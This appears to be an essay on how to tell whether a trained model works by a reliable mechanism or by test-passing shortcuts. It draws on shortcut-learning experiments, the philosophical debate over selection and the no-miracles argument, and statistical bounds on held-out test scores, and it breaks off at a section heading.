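# Distinguishing reliable mechanisms from test-passing heuristics in trained models

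## What it means for a trained model to work by a reliable mechanism

A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers judge it mainly by counting how many questions with known answers it gets right. This score is a poor guide to the model's *mechanism*, the computation that turns inputs into outputs, because two models with the same score can work in quite different ways.

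Suppose a team trains and tests an image classifier on photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The classifier gets every test photograph right, but it labels a cow on a beach "camel" because it has been sorting green pictures from beige ones. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents a similar thought experiment, in which most cows are on pasture and most camels are in deserts.

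Something similar happens with real photographs. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed pictures of cows to a commercial image-recognition service. It labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and not "cow". They also trained a classifier on pictures from ten wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, not the cow-and-camel classifier that later papers sometimes credit to them. It named the wrong animal in 19% of pictures taken by the same cameras on days left out of the training, and in 41% of pictures from nine other cameras in the region, although the species were the same and the overall mix of animals was similar. Cropping each picture down to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20% but did not close the gap, which suggests that the scenery was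 only part of the problem.

### Training, the held-out test and distribution shift

Training starts with a function that has many adjustable numbers and a collection of examples, each an input paired with its correct answer. *Gradient descent*, the standard method, repeatedly changes each number slightly in the direction that lowers the model's error on the examples. Because the calculation uses only the error, a change that makes the classifier better at spotting humps and one that makes it better at spotting sand are treated the same if they lower the error equally. Developers of language models also train with an *outcome reward*, a signal that depends only on whether the final answer is right. They usually also compare several candidates, keep those that meet some standard and discard the rest. This is called *selection*, and philosophers disagree about whether it explains why the surviving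 candidates succeed.

A model can do well on its training examples by storing them. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, point out that a deep neural network trained on pure noise will fit the noise closely and then fail on new examples. So developers use a *held-out test*, made up of examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training. Write P for the source (formally, a probability distribution over pairs of input and answer) and f for the model. The accuracy of f is the probability that f(X) = Y for a fresh pair (X, Y) from P, and the share of test examples that f gets right is an unbiased estimate of it. A larger test makes a large error in this estimate less likely, provided nobody used the test to choose the model.

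That assurance does not extend beyond P. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it later meets. Data from the same source as the training and test data are *in-distribution*, and data from a changed source are *out-of-distribution*. The cow on the beach is one example of a shift. Grote and colleagues mention another from Covid-19, where many of the early symptoms lost their predictive value as the virus mutated.

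The common practice of shuffling data before splitting it into training and test sets makes such trouble hard to foresee. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that the handwritten digits in the original NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions, and that the makers of MNIST, the popular benchmark derived from it, shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the test fit the statistical theory, but it also discards the record of how the data vary between groups of writers, which would have shown which patterns hold across groups.

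### Three claims about a successful model

Saying that a model works can mean three things. The weakest claim is that its answers so far were right, which can be checked directly. A stronger claim is that its answers will be right on similar data, which a held-out test supports. The strongest is that its mechanism tracks what makes the answers right, so that the output changes when the animal changes and stays the same when only the scenery does. The cow-and-camel classifier satisfies the first two claims, since it was right on its test and would be right on another thousand pictures from the same source. It fails the third because its output does not depend on the animal at all.

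*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) gives a starker example. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that never reports it will be right 98% of the time, on old and new patients alike, even though its output has no connection to whether a patient is ill. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader criticism that benchmarks, the field's standard public tests, show whether models perform well but not why.

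In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sort decision rules into nested sets that nearly match the three claims. Some rules work on the training data, some of those also work on a held-out test, and fewer still, the "intended" solutions, keep working when the data change systematically. To illustrate, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three give the same answers on any test from the same source. When the experimenters changed the locations, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had been using location.

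The match is not exact because Geirhos and colleagues sort rules by how they perform on new data, and a rule can work on one kind of new data but fail on another. For example, pictures with stars and moons of random size would have ruled out pixel-counting, but the location rule would still have scored perfectly.

Here, a *reliable mechanism* is one that gives right answers across the whole range of conditions one cares about, and does so because it tracks what makes those answers right. Not everyone thinks the second condition is needed. Computational reliabilists, as Grote and colleagues describe them, hold that a history of correct outputs, backed by safeguards such as varied testing and expert judgement, can justify trust in a model without examining how it works inside. Vandenburgh objects that a belief based on the wrong features could easily have been wrong, and so is not knowledge.

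*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes two imagined models whose outputs both match some phenomenon perfectly, although only one shares the phenomenon's structure. Comparing their outputs cannot tell them apart. If the match held under every condition that mattered, a user who wanted only answers would have no reason to prefer either model. But nobody checks every condition, and the mechanism determines what the model will do in the unchecked ones.

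### Two ways to succeed by chance

A model without a reliable mechanism can still pass its test, and luck can bring this about in two quite different ways.

*Sampling luck* is success due to which examples happened to be in the test. A classifier that tosses a coin for each photograph has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten in a row right. Among a thousand such classifiers, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 62%. Sampling luck becomes less likely as the test grows. With 100 photographs, the chance for each classifier drops below one in 10³⁰, so a perfect score is extremely unlikely even among a thousand of them.

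An *accidental correlation* is a regularity that holds throughout the training and test data but not in general. If every cow in the source stands on grass and every camel on sand, a rule that identifies the animal by its background gets every test photograph from that source right, however many there are. If 2% of the source's photographs break the pattern, the rule scores about 98%, and a larger test from the same source only gives a more precise estimate of that figure.

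Vandenburgh argues that when a model gets answers right by depending on the wrong features, the luck is part of the process itself. Vandenburgh contrasts this with someone who glances at a clock stuck at 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14. Reading clocks is normally a sound method, so the luck there lies in the surroundings, and a few more glances during the day would expose the fault.

Arjovsky and colleagues work through a small numerical case. Let X₁ be a cause of Y, and X₂ an effect of Y:

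- X₁ is random, with variance σ²
- Y is X₁ plus noise, also of variance σ²
- X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1

The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ alone multiplies X₁ by 1, whatever σ² is. The best prediction from X₂ alone multiplies X₂ by σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.95 when σ² is 10 and 0.98 when it is 20. When σ² is 10 and both variables are used, the standard fitting method gives the effect, X₂, a weight of 0.91 and the cause, X₁, only 0.09, because the effect is the less noisy indicator. More data from that source would only make the estimates of those weights more precise. The weights fail when something breaks the link between Y and X₂, and the error then has no upper limit, since X₂ could take any value. The multiplier for X₂ differs from source to source, which is the warning sign. Similarly, if 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture and 90% of those in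 another do, the link between cows and green is strong but unstable, and pooling the photographs hides the instability.

A correlation described as "accidental" can still have a cause, since cows stand on grass to graze. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, separates correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing over water, from those that biased collection puts into a dataset, such as a photographer's signature found only on the waterbird pictures. It calls the second kind "sampling-induced", though they don't arise from chance in sampling. Collecting more pictures in the same way removes neither kind. The survey also notes that the task determines which correlations are unwanted. A model that sorts photographs by habitat, for example, should rely on the background rather than the bird.

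A *shortcut* is a rule that relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training and test data but does not determine it. Geirhos and colleagues use the word to cover problems that researchers had already studied under other names, including "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect", which is named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces. They also describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. They report that even datasets larger by orders of magnitude still contain many opportunities for shortcuts. Outside textbook cases, it can be hard to say which features count as shortcuts because, as Grote and colleagues caution, people often know too little about what causes what.

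### Why a heuristic need not be unreliable

A shortcut is a kind of *heuristic*, a simple rule that gives the right answer for some inputs but is not guaranteed to do so for others. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a heuristic as a rule that disagrees with the correct rule on at least one input. This definition includes rules that err rarely and rules that err often, whether or not other rules compensate for their errors.

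Sasaki and colleagues give the example of asking which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m. "Pick the larger number" is a heuristic, and so is "pick the larger unit". The correct rule adds the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers to the difference between the logarithms of the two unit sizes, and the sign of the sum gives the answer. Here the sum is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. The language models they tested behaved much as if they were weighing rough versions of the two cues against each other. Accuracy was high where the cues agreed, and errors clustered where the cues conflicted and nearly cancelled. The correct rule sums the same two differences at full precision, so in this task a heuristic and an exact method can differ only in how precisely they represent those differences. Sasaki and colleagues add that both may coexist inside one model.

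Partial rules can also make up for one another's gaps. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced arithmetic in several language models to a *circuit*, a subset of a model's components that accounts for most of its behaviour on one task. Inside it they found a "bag of heuristics", many small units that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, one such unit makes answers from 150 to 180 more likely, which leaves 31 candidates. A second rule requiring the last digit to be 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and a third requiring an answer below 165 would leave only 158. Together these rules give the exact answer, though none of them performs a subtraction. Whether the rules in a real model leave gaps has to be checked case by case.

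*Why Humble Farmers May in Fact Grow Bigger Potatoes*, an article on decision-making in sport, cites findings from many fields that people can judge more accurately with simple rules of thumb than with strategies that use more information.

An exact procedure can also fail outside its range. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeating. In the 1980s the computer scientist Jon Bentley published a version that he had proved correct and tested. Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that it contained a bug, and that his own version in Java's standard library had the same one. Both programs located the middle by adding the lowest and highest positions and halving the sum. On a list of roughly a billion entries, the sum can exceed 2³¹ − 1, the largest whole number the variable can hold. It then wraps round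 to a negative value, and the Java program stops with an error. Nobody in the 1980s had lists that long, and the Java bug went unreported for about nine years.

A mechanism is reliable only relative to a range of conditions, and a simple rule may be reliable over a range where an elaborate one is not. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose a demanding check for any claim to have found a model's real mechanism. The account should predict what the model does when conditions change in a controlled way that leaves the mechanism intact but breaks the competing shortcuts. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes making inspection of the mechanism part of evaluation, provided that the inspection methods find the same mechanism each time.

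Some of the evidence on whether trained models meet such standards comes from philosophical arguments about selection, the statistics of testing and the theory of training. Experimenters also run tests designed to make shortcuts fail, compare many models with equal scores, and reverse-engineer models, often using *ablation*, which means disabling part of a model to see what changes in its output. The rest of the evidence comes from failures of systems already in use.

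## Whether selection explains why a successful model succeeds

Developers keep models that score well and discard the rest, so one answer to why a model in use gets things right is that it would have been discarded otherwise. Philosophers of science have argued since 1980 over whether this kind of answer explains anything. They were discussing scientific theories, which are also kept because they pass tests, and much of the argument applies to trained models.

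### Mice, theories and tennis players

Scientific realists believe that our best theories are at least approximately true, including what they say about things nobody can observe directly, such as electrons. Their best-known argument, the *no-miracles argument*, is that the many correct predictions of these theories would be a miracle if the theories were badly wrong about what the world contains. Hilary Putnam stated it briefly in 1975.

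Bas van Fraassen, an antirealist, replied in *The Scientific Image* (1980) with a comparison to natural selection. A Darwinian can explain why mice run from cats without supposing that a mouse recognises the cat as an enemy and so has a thought that matches a fact about the world. Species that could not cope with their enemies died out, so the mice that remain are those that run. Theories also compete. Scientists drop the ones whose predictions fail, and the survivors are those that "latched on to the actual regularities in nature". On this account, known as *selectionism*, we should expect current theories to succeed whether or not they are right about electrons.

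Jarrett Leplin objected in 1997 that strict entry standards at Wimbledon explain why the finalists, whoever they are, play so well, but not why these particular people do. If anything, their ability explains how they got through the earlier rounds. Philip Kitcher had complained in 1993 that van Fraassen's version of Darwinism was shallow. Biologists observe that surviving species were fit, but they also try to explain what about the organisms and their surroundings made them fit. Park (2014), in *On the Evolutionary Defense of Scientific Antirealism*, adds that a theory first makes true predictions and then survives, so its survival cannot be the cause of its success.

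The same objection can be made about a trained model. A buyer who learns that an animal classifier beat 500 rivals knows why the company has an accurate classifier to sell, but not whether the classifier relies on the animal or the grass in the image.

Eric Barnes showed in 2002 that the two sides were partly answering different questions. One question is why scientists are so good at choosing successful theories. Barnes called the claim that only realism can answer it the *miraculous choice argument*. The other question is why the particular theories they chose are successful, and he called the same claim about this question the *miraculous theory argument*. Selectionism is a natural reply to the first argument but does not seem to answer the second.

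Van Fraassen did have an answer to Leplin's question. He thought that a theory succeeds because the observable regularities it describes do hold, and that not every regularity has a further explanation. Some realists find this circular, and others think it would be a miracle if a theory just happened to fit everything observable. But the same kind of answer is correct for the cow-and-camel classifier, which succeeds on its test because cows do stand on grass in that source of photographs. This explains why this particular model succeeds, but it gives no reason to expect the model to recognise a cow on a beach. So even a good answer to Leplin's question may not reveal a reliable mechanism.

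### The psychic hired from a pool of 100,000

Boyce (2018), in *The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument*, defends selectionism while granting Leplin's and Kitcher's complaint, which he calls the "missing explanation objection". He argues that even if antirealists have no adequate explanation of why any particular theory succeeds, they do not need one, because its success might as well be an extraordinary coincidence.

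His example is a company called Psychics-R-Us. A client who wants a genuine psychic uses a random number generator to pick a three-digit number, 137, and types it into the company's computer. A woman named Clara, who has had no hint of the number, says it is 137. The client is impressed, but then learns that the company asked 100,000 candidates to guess, had its computer discard everyone who was wrong, and chose Clara at random from the rest.

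There are 1,000 possible numbers, so if all 100,000 people are guessing, about 100 will be right. The chance that nobody is right is less than one in 10⁴³, so the company was practically certain to find someone like Clara whether or not psychics exist. If the client picks a second number, each guesser who got the first one right has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting it, the same as each guesser the computer discarded.

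The company refuses a refund. It admits that the procedure explains why Boyce's client heard from somebody with the right number, but insists that the client has not explained how Clara got it right. The client can accept this and still want the money back. It is surprising that Clara in particular was right, but given what the client knows about the pool and the filter, the reasonable conclusion is still that she guessed.

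Boyce notes that the case is easy to change to meet the objection that good theories are right repeatedly, while Clara was right once. In the changed version, the client enters the three digits one at a time, and the computer discards wrong guessers after each. Guessing then leaves about 10,000 candidates after the first digit, 1,000 after the second and 100 after the third. Each of the last 100 has been right three times in a row, but none is better than chance at guessing a fourth digit.

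### What Clara's success is evidence for

Boyce does not deny that Clara's success is evidence that she is psychic, and he does not need to, because even strong evidence can leave this unlikely. Suppose exactly one of the 100,000 candidates is a real psychic who is never wrong. If Clara is the psychic, she will certainly pass the filter and then have about a 1 in 100 chance of being drawn from the survivors. If she is a guesser, her chance of passing and being drawn is about 1 in 100,000. Her selection is therefore about a thousand times more likely if she is psychic, which makes it strong evidence. But her chance of being the psychic was 1 in 100,000 before the filter was applied, and a thousandfold increase only raises it to about 1 in 100.

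The client could have worked out that final figure without hearing Clara's name. Whoever the computer picked would have about a 1 in 100 chance of being psychic, and learning that it was Clara doesn't change that chance.

The general argument has the same shape. Boyce calls a theory *truthlike* if it is true, approximately true, or has whatever similar property a realist prefers. For a particular theory t, write:

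- E for "t is successful"
- T for "t is truthlike"
- W for "scientists discard unsuccessful theories and keep successful ones"
- S for "this process selected t"
- T* for "whichever theory this process selects is truthlike"

The realist assumes that P(E | T) is high and P(E | not T) is low. It follows that t's success strongly confirms that t is truthlike. Adding W to the background knowledge changes neither premise, which is why the missing explanation objection seems so strong.

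Boyce first insists on using all the evidence. We know that t is successful, but we also know S, that the process selected t, which is a stronger fact because the process selects only successful theories. He grants that S, like t's success, is much more likely if t is truthlike than if it is not. He then notes that, once we know t is the theory selected, "t is truthlike" (T) and "whichever theory the process selects is truthlike" (T*) are either both true or both false, so P(T | S, W) = P(T* | S, W). The question is therefore whether learning S should raise our confidence in T*.

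Boyce thinks that learning which theory won should not make us more confident that the winner is truthlike. Unless something marked t out beforehand as truthlike, we have no more reason to expect the process to pick t if it picks only truthlike theories than if it does not. That is, P(S | T*, W) is no greater than P(S | W). Someone who had good reason to doubt T* before learning which theory won therefore has just as good a reason to doubt afterwards that the winner is truthlike.

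This argument shows that if selection adequately explains why scientists end up with successful theories, the antirealist has nothing further to explain about the success of particular theories. Boyce does not claim that selection does adequately explain this. For it to do so, it must be the case that, for all the antirealist can reasonably tell, the pool contains plenty of successful theories that are not truthlike, and the selection process does not strongly favour the truthlike ones. He concludes that realists and antirealists should stop arguing about the success of particular theories and argue instead about how scientists come to choose successful ones. Magnus, discussing Barnes's work, is also sympathetic to dropping the miraculous theory argument.

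The argument about theories can go no further here, because nobody can list the successful theories that scientists never thought of. The position is somewhat better with trained models. Using their pictures of stars and moons, for example, Geirhos and colleagues could list rules that would pass the test and then find out which one the network had learned. Gradient descent adjusts one candidate step by step rather than choosing among finished ones, but we still need to ask which rules could have passed and which of them training favours.

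Kitcher's curiosity is still reasonable, even given Boyce's conclusion. The client may not be *owed* an account of how Clara got the number, but anyone about to rely on her would benefit from watching her work. Boyce argues that how much a success proves by itself depends on the pool and the filter.

### Novel predictions

Realists reply that good theories also predict things that nobody used in building them, which a theory that survived by luck should be unable to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* describes a version of the no-miracles argument that counts only these *novel* successes, because a theory's fit to the facts it was built around is much less impressive.

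Boyce first responds that the objection does not affect his conditional claim, because novel predictions could make selectionism implausible only by showing that it cannot explain why scientists choose so well. He also tries to answer the objection directly. If the fact to be explained is that all our current theories have a record of successful novel predictions, then those predictions were further rounds of selection, and theories that failed them were discarded.

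The *rate* of success is harder to explain, as James Robert Brown argued in 1985. Scientists seem to adopt theories that go on to make correct novel predictions more often than chance would allow. Boyce suggests counting the failures as well, since scientists have often rejected theories because their novel predictions turned out wrong. He also cites K. Brad Wray, who points to false theories that predicted well. Joseph Priestley used the false theory that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston to predict, correctly, that hydrogen would have reducing properties. John Dalton and Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac used the equally mistaken theory that heat is a fluid to predict that all gases expand equally when heated. The Stanford Encyclopedia also lists some of Kepler's claims and all of Ptolemy's astronomy. Many realists answer that the parts of such theories that the predictions depended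 on were true and survive in later theories. Antirealists reply with cases in which, they say, those parts were false too.

Boyce's most useful suggestion for thinking about models is an analogy with a club that admits only the rich. The admission rule explains why the club has unusually many lottery winners, although being rich does not explain how any given member won. Similarly, scientific testing might favour theories that fit everything observable, which would raise the rate of successful novel predictions even if testing never favoured truth about the unobservable.

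A held-out test selects models the way the club's admission rule selects members. If a company keeps only the models that pass, most of them should do well on next month's data, as long as those data are like last month's. This would be true even if every one of the models relied on shortcuts.

Boyce also considers our confidence that theories will pass tests nobody has yet run. He suggests that we may not be entitled to as much confidence as we feel, or that it may rest on how severe the testing has been, an idea he takes from Larry Laudan. Clara's record does not justify such confidence, because a test that a pool of 100 guessers can pass is not severe for a pool of that size.

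### Wray's defence of selectionism

Wray has done the most to develop van Fraassen's two paragraphs into a full position. *Grounding the Selectionist Explanation for the Success of Science* (van der Merwe, 2023) describes Wray as trying to explain why we have successful theories at all, rather than why a specific theory succeeds or what feature successful theories share. Wray also treats success as relative, so a theory only has to do better than its existing competitors by standards that scientists set for themselves. Given that, he writes, "it should not surprise us that our current theories are successful".

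Van der Merwe objects that this puts too much weight on scientists' interests and too little on the world. If the community's preferences decided what counts as success, theories would go in and out of fashion as styles of art do, and mostly they don't. He thinks this is because scientists insist on testing theories against the physical world, which doesn't depend on their preferences. Both points apply to benchmarks. The winner on a public leaderboard has only beaten the other entries, by a measure that people chose. But the entrants can't change which answers count as correct, so winning also reflects whatever patterns the test data contain.

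Wray claims two further advantages for selectionism, which Park disputes. It explains why once-successful theories later fail, and how rival theories can be successful at the same time. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, could not account for Galileo's observations of the phases of Venus. A realist who attributed its earlier success to its truth would struggle to explain this failure, because a theory does not stop being true. Park replies that the realist can say the replacement was closer to the truth. If a hundred people in Los Angeles each take one step towards the White House, they all get nearer to it even though none of them arrives. For models, Wray's explanation of failure is often more natural. If a classifier that has worked for years fails after a hospital buys new scanners, we need not suppose that it ever tracked the disease. It may have stayed in use only because it had never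 been run on images that would reveal its flaw.

Critics also asked Wray why theories that succeeded in the past should keep succeeding. He answered that nobody is surprised when a species that has survived so far keeps surviving, unless its environment has changed or new competitors have arrived. That answer may be adequate for theories, but the exception matters in machine learning, because users want to know what a model will do when its environment changes, and they can't infer that from its success in the old one.

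The comparison with biology may not extend far. Egg and Hämmerli (2023) conclude in *Running Mice and Successful Theories* that central arguments on both sides, including Wray's, rest on a poor understanding of Darwinism. Boyce's case avoids this problem because it needs only a pool of candidates and a filter.

Park (2022), in *The Realist and Selectionist Explanations for the Success of Science*, reports Lee's proposal that the realist and selectionist explanations complement each other, and objects that Lee assumes realism is true. With a trained model, one can accept both kinds of explanation without taking a position on realism. The company has the classifier because it scored well, and it scored well because of how it works, whether it uses a reliable mechanism or relies on the colour of the grass.

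### The no-miracles argument for AI

In *Does the no-miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) ask whether the successes of machine learning call for the same explanation that realists give for the successes of science. They side with Leplin about selection. They say the explanation must show why a system in its present state predicts well, and that the system's history is irrelevant. AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure system from the AI company DeepMind, would perform just as well if it had suddenly come into existence, fully formed, on the company's servers.

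They begin by repairing a well-known flaw in the argument. Even if a true theory would probably succeed and a false theory would probably fail, a successful theory may not be probably true, because that also depends on how common true theories are. Overlooking this is the *base-rate fallacy*. For example, if true theories succeed 90% of the time and false ones 10%, but only 1% of theories are true, a successful theory has only about an 8% chance of being true.

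The repair, which they take from Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann, is to bring in the observed rate of success across a whole field. For AI the argument runs:

- Given that rate, a system that accurately represents its target has a high probability of success.
- Given that rate, a system that does not accurately represent its target has a low probability of success.
- Therefore, given that rate, a successful system probably represents its target accurately.

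The success rate matters because it can be used to calculate how many models are accurate. Rowbottom and colleagues give a numerical example for theories, and the calculation is the same for models. Suppose accurate models succeed with probability 0.9, inaccurate ones with probability 0.1, and 30% of all models succeed. If a is the share of models that are accurate, then 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.3, so a = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Out of 1,000 models, 250 are accurate, and 225 of those succeed. Of the 750 inaccurate models, 75 succeed. Accurate models therefore account for 225 of the 300 successes, or 75%. So a successful model can be likely to be accurate even when most models fail.

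The success rate has to include the models that failed. Developers kept only models that succeeded, so counting only those gives a rate of 100%, which no mixture of 90% and 10% can produce. This is again Boyce's point about the size of the pool, that the models developers discarded are part of the evidence about the ones they kept.

Much of the paper defends the idea that AI systems can represent things. AlphaFold 2 contains no sentences that could be true or false, so the paper discusses accuracy instead of truth, as one might with a map. Some philosophers hold that nothing represents unless somebody intends it to. The paper replies that, on the leading theories of mind, brain states represent things without anyone intending them to, and that a network's internal states could do the same. It extends the argument to simpler systems such as decision trees, whose if-then rules are visible.

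AlphaFold 2, their main example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. At CASP14, a competition that compares predictions with structures found by experiment, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. The first of its two main stages compares the sequence with those of evolutionary relatives, uses known structures as templates, and produces a hypothesis about the shape. The second turns that hypothesis into positions for the backbone and side chains, and refines them repeatedly. The designers also built in geometrical constraints that any physically possible structure must satisfy.

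Rowbottom and colleagues find it natural to suppose that a system like AlphaFold 2 would probably succeed if it represented proteins accurately and probably fail if it did not. They ask the reader to imagine a version that systematically violated the geometrical constraints, and it is hard to believe that such a version would have won. They admit that AlphaFold 2 is too opaque for anyone to say how it represents proteins. They conclude that their argument and the original no-miracles argument succeed or fail together, without claiming that theirs is sound. They also point out that an antirealist could use the AI version to make the original look absurd.

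*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) goes further and endorses the inference. It argues that neural networks predict new data so well that their success would be miraculous unless their internal representations corresponded, at least approximately, to things in the world.

### Is success unlikely without accurate representation?

The AI argument depends on its second premise, that an inaccurate system would probably fail. The imagined version of AlphaFold 2 supports this premise only for gross, systematic errors that would spoil most predictions. A shortcut is a different kind of inaccuracy. The cow-and-camel classifier does not represent animals at all, but it is certain to pass its test.

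*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists several ways a model might come to predict accurately. The model may have learned a real causal structure, a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or an accidental regularity in its training data.

The share of successful models that are accurate falls quickly as inaccurate models become more likely to succeed. In the example, accurate models succeed 90% of the time and 30% of all models succeed. With those figures fixed, 75% of successful models are accurate when an inaccurate model's probability of success is 0.1, as before. The share falls to about 43% at 0.2, 23% at 0.25, and zero at 0.3, where inaccurate models account for every success. Few inaccurate models would need shortcuts to have this effect. Suppose a model with a good shortcut passes the test as often as an accurate model does, and any other inaccurate model passes 1%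 of the time. If one inaccurate model in ten has a good shortcut, the probability that an inaccurate model succeeds is about 0.1. If a little over one in five does, the probability is 0.2, and a successful model is more likely to be inaccurate than accurate.

The proportions are invented, and nobody knows the real ones in general. But a small change in how common shortcuts are can reverse the argument's conclusion, so the second premise needs evidence other than the score being explained.

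It also matters what the model is supposed to represent. The cow-and-camel classifier represents the colour of the ground quite accurately, but Rowbottom and colleagues require accuracy about the system's "task-related" target, and the ground is not part of that target. This distinction is harder to apply to AlphaFold 2. A system might predict shapes well by exploiting resemblances between related proteins, without representing the forces that make proteins fold. It would then be accurate about structure, which is its task, but might still go wrong on a protein with no close relatives. Experimenters have since tested whether the predictions of protein-structure models are consistent with basic physics.

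Rowbottom and colleagues discuss a similar case, the discovery of Neptune. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unseen planet must be. Besides Newton's laws, he relied on the Titius–Bode law, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the known planets, which put the new planet's orbit at about twice the size of Uranus's. It is actually about 1.6 times the size. Rowbottom and colleagues call the law far from approximately true, though it works well for some planets. They conclude that a no-miracles argument should be about the accuracy of the whole predictive apparatus rather than of each part. That seems right, but it means the argument supports a weaker conclusion about a model. The Titius–Bode law helped to predict Neptune's position, although it just happened to hold for the planets then known. A model that is accurate on the whole can contain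 similar patterns, and its next prediction may depend on one of them.

Defenders could set a stricter standard for success. In later work from 2026, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel assume that getting its training examples right is not enough to make a deep learning model empirically successful. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) responds with a dilemma. If success requires novel prediction in the full sense, the premises of the AI argument cannot be met, because machine-learning models do not make such predictions. If the standard is relaxed to include success on out-of-distribution inputs, the outputs are more like a theory's fit to the data it was built around, and the success is no longer a miracle that needs explaining.

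The second half of that dilemma seems too strong as an objection to every inference from success to mechanism. A classifier that recognises cows on beaches, in snow and in living rooms has made no novel prediction in the philosophers' sense, but its success would still be hard to explain if it were sorting by the colour of the ground. Each change of setting makes success less likely for any model whose shortcut depends on the old setting, which is what the second premise needs. This success is evidence only against shortcuts that the changes would disrupt, so the classifier might still depend on, say, the camera angle.

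### A second number and a hidden cue

Extending Boyce's case shows why more testing helps in one way but not in another. Suppose the client, dissatisfied with Clara, asks every survivor of the first round to name a second, independently chosen number. About 100 guessers are left, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so there is roughly a 90% chance that all of them are eliminated. Asking for a third number makes a lucky survivor extremely unlikely.

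The pool now also includes 20 candidates who can see the client's screen reflected in a window, which the client doesn't know. They are not psychic, but they get every number right. To be generous, the pool also includes one real psychic. The expected numbers of survivors are as follows.

| | Guessers | Candidates who see the reflection | Psychic |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 99,979 | 20 | 1 |
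| After one number | about 100 | 20 | 1 |
| After two numbers | about 0.1 | 20 | 1 |
| After three numbers | about 0.0001 | 20 | 1 |

After one number, a survivor picked at random has less than a 1% chance of being the psychic, mostly because so many guessers remain. After two numbers, the guessers have almost certainly gone, and the chance rises to nearly 5%. Typing a thousand more numbers at the same desk would not raise it further, because the psychic and the 20 others give identical answers every time. The client would then have overwhelming evidence that the survivors are not guessing, and might easily mistake it for evidence that they are psychic.

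The difference between sampling luck and an accidental correlation also applies to a pool of candidates. As long as the client sat at that desk, the company could truthfully advertise that its survivors had named a thousand numbers without a mistake and would name the next one too. If the client types one number in a room without a window, each of the 20 has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it, so anyone who gets it right is about 98% likely to be the psychic.

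## What a held-out test shows and what it leaves open

A good score on a held-out test is weaker evidence when the model was chosen from many, because one of them may have scored well by luck. Developers usually know how many models they tried. They can use a standard formula, with that number and the size of the test, to calculate a limit on how far luck is likely to have moved the scores.

### How far luck can move a score

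Take one finished model and n fresh test examples from the source P. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the model's score on those examples differs from its true accuracy on P by more than some margin ε:

P(|score − accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

A developer choosing among N models needs all N scores to be close to the truth at once. The probability that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, or 2Ne^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of error the developer will accept, and solving for ε gives:

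ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 models, 10,000 test items and a 5% risk, ln(2N/δ) is ln 40,000, or about 10.6. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.023. So with at least 95% probability, all 1,000 scores lie within about 2.3 percentage points of their models' true accuracy on the source.

The number of models has little effect, because only its logarithm enters the formula. The margin is 1.4 points for one model and 3.0 points for a million. The size of the test has a much larger effect. With 100 items instead of 10,000, the margin for 1,000 models is 23 points.

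If every score is within 2.3 points of the model's true accuracy, the top scorer may not be the most accurate model, but the developer loses at most 4.6 points of accuracy by picking it. The top scorer's accuracy is at most 2.3 points below its score. That score is at least as high as the most accurate model's score, which is at most 2.3 points below that model's accuracy.

The formula works for any model, however complicated. Training scores have no such general guarantee, because training can pick any rule from a huge family. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, explains that a guarantee for training scores must cover every rule in the family at once, which is possible only if the family is simple enough. The usual measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. It is 1 for rules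 that label a number "yes" if it is above some threshold. Such rules can give a single number either label, but none can label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no". A network that can fit any labels on its whole training set has a VC dimension at least as large as that set, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful. Developers of deep networks therefore depend heavily on held-out tests.

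### What the guarantee assumes

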